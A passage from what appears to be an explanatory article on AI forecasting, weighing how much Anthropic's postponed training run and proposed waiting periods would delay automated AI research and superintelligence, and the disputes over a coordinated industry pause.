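| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every improvement, from January 2027 | about 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

The delay was only two or three days out of 42 because Anthropic postponed one training run and kept its researchers, their experiments and its existing models at work. Most of what drives progress in the forecasting model carried on, so the small delay doesn't prove that nothing can stop the trend. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. In the other rows, the same model's estimate rises to weeks or months when the restraint is repeated.

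Competition would make a pause by a single company even less effective. Suppose one company would reach some capability on day 300 and a rival on day 303. If the first company stops all work for 42 days, the capability arrives only three days late, when the rival reaches it.

Longer waiting periods would not delay superintelligence by much either. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would cause a delay of 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might buy "an extra year or two", and 126 days is roughly a sixth to a third of that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) had compared the first proposal to slowing a car from 90 km/h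 to 50 in fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thinks that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

All of these numbers come from a model that gave the November speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance, so the exact days aren't very reliable. The ordering is more reliable, because it follows from how much work each step stops. The six-week delay is evidence that a small gesture by one firm barely moves the date, but it doesn't show what an agreement among all the firms would do, since Anthropic didn't test that and Lifland's figure doesn't describe it.

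Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's plan for such an agreement aims to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. The plan rests on the view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can choose to have it later. Lifland wants companies to pause immediately, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate. Amodei rejects a general pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first. This dispute depends more on whether China would accept limits than on anything in a capability chart, just as the dispute over the proposed cap on missile tests depended more on whether Moscow would.
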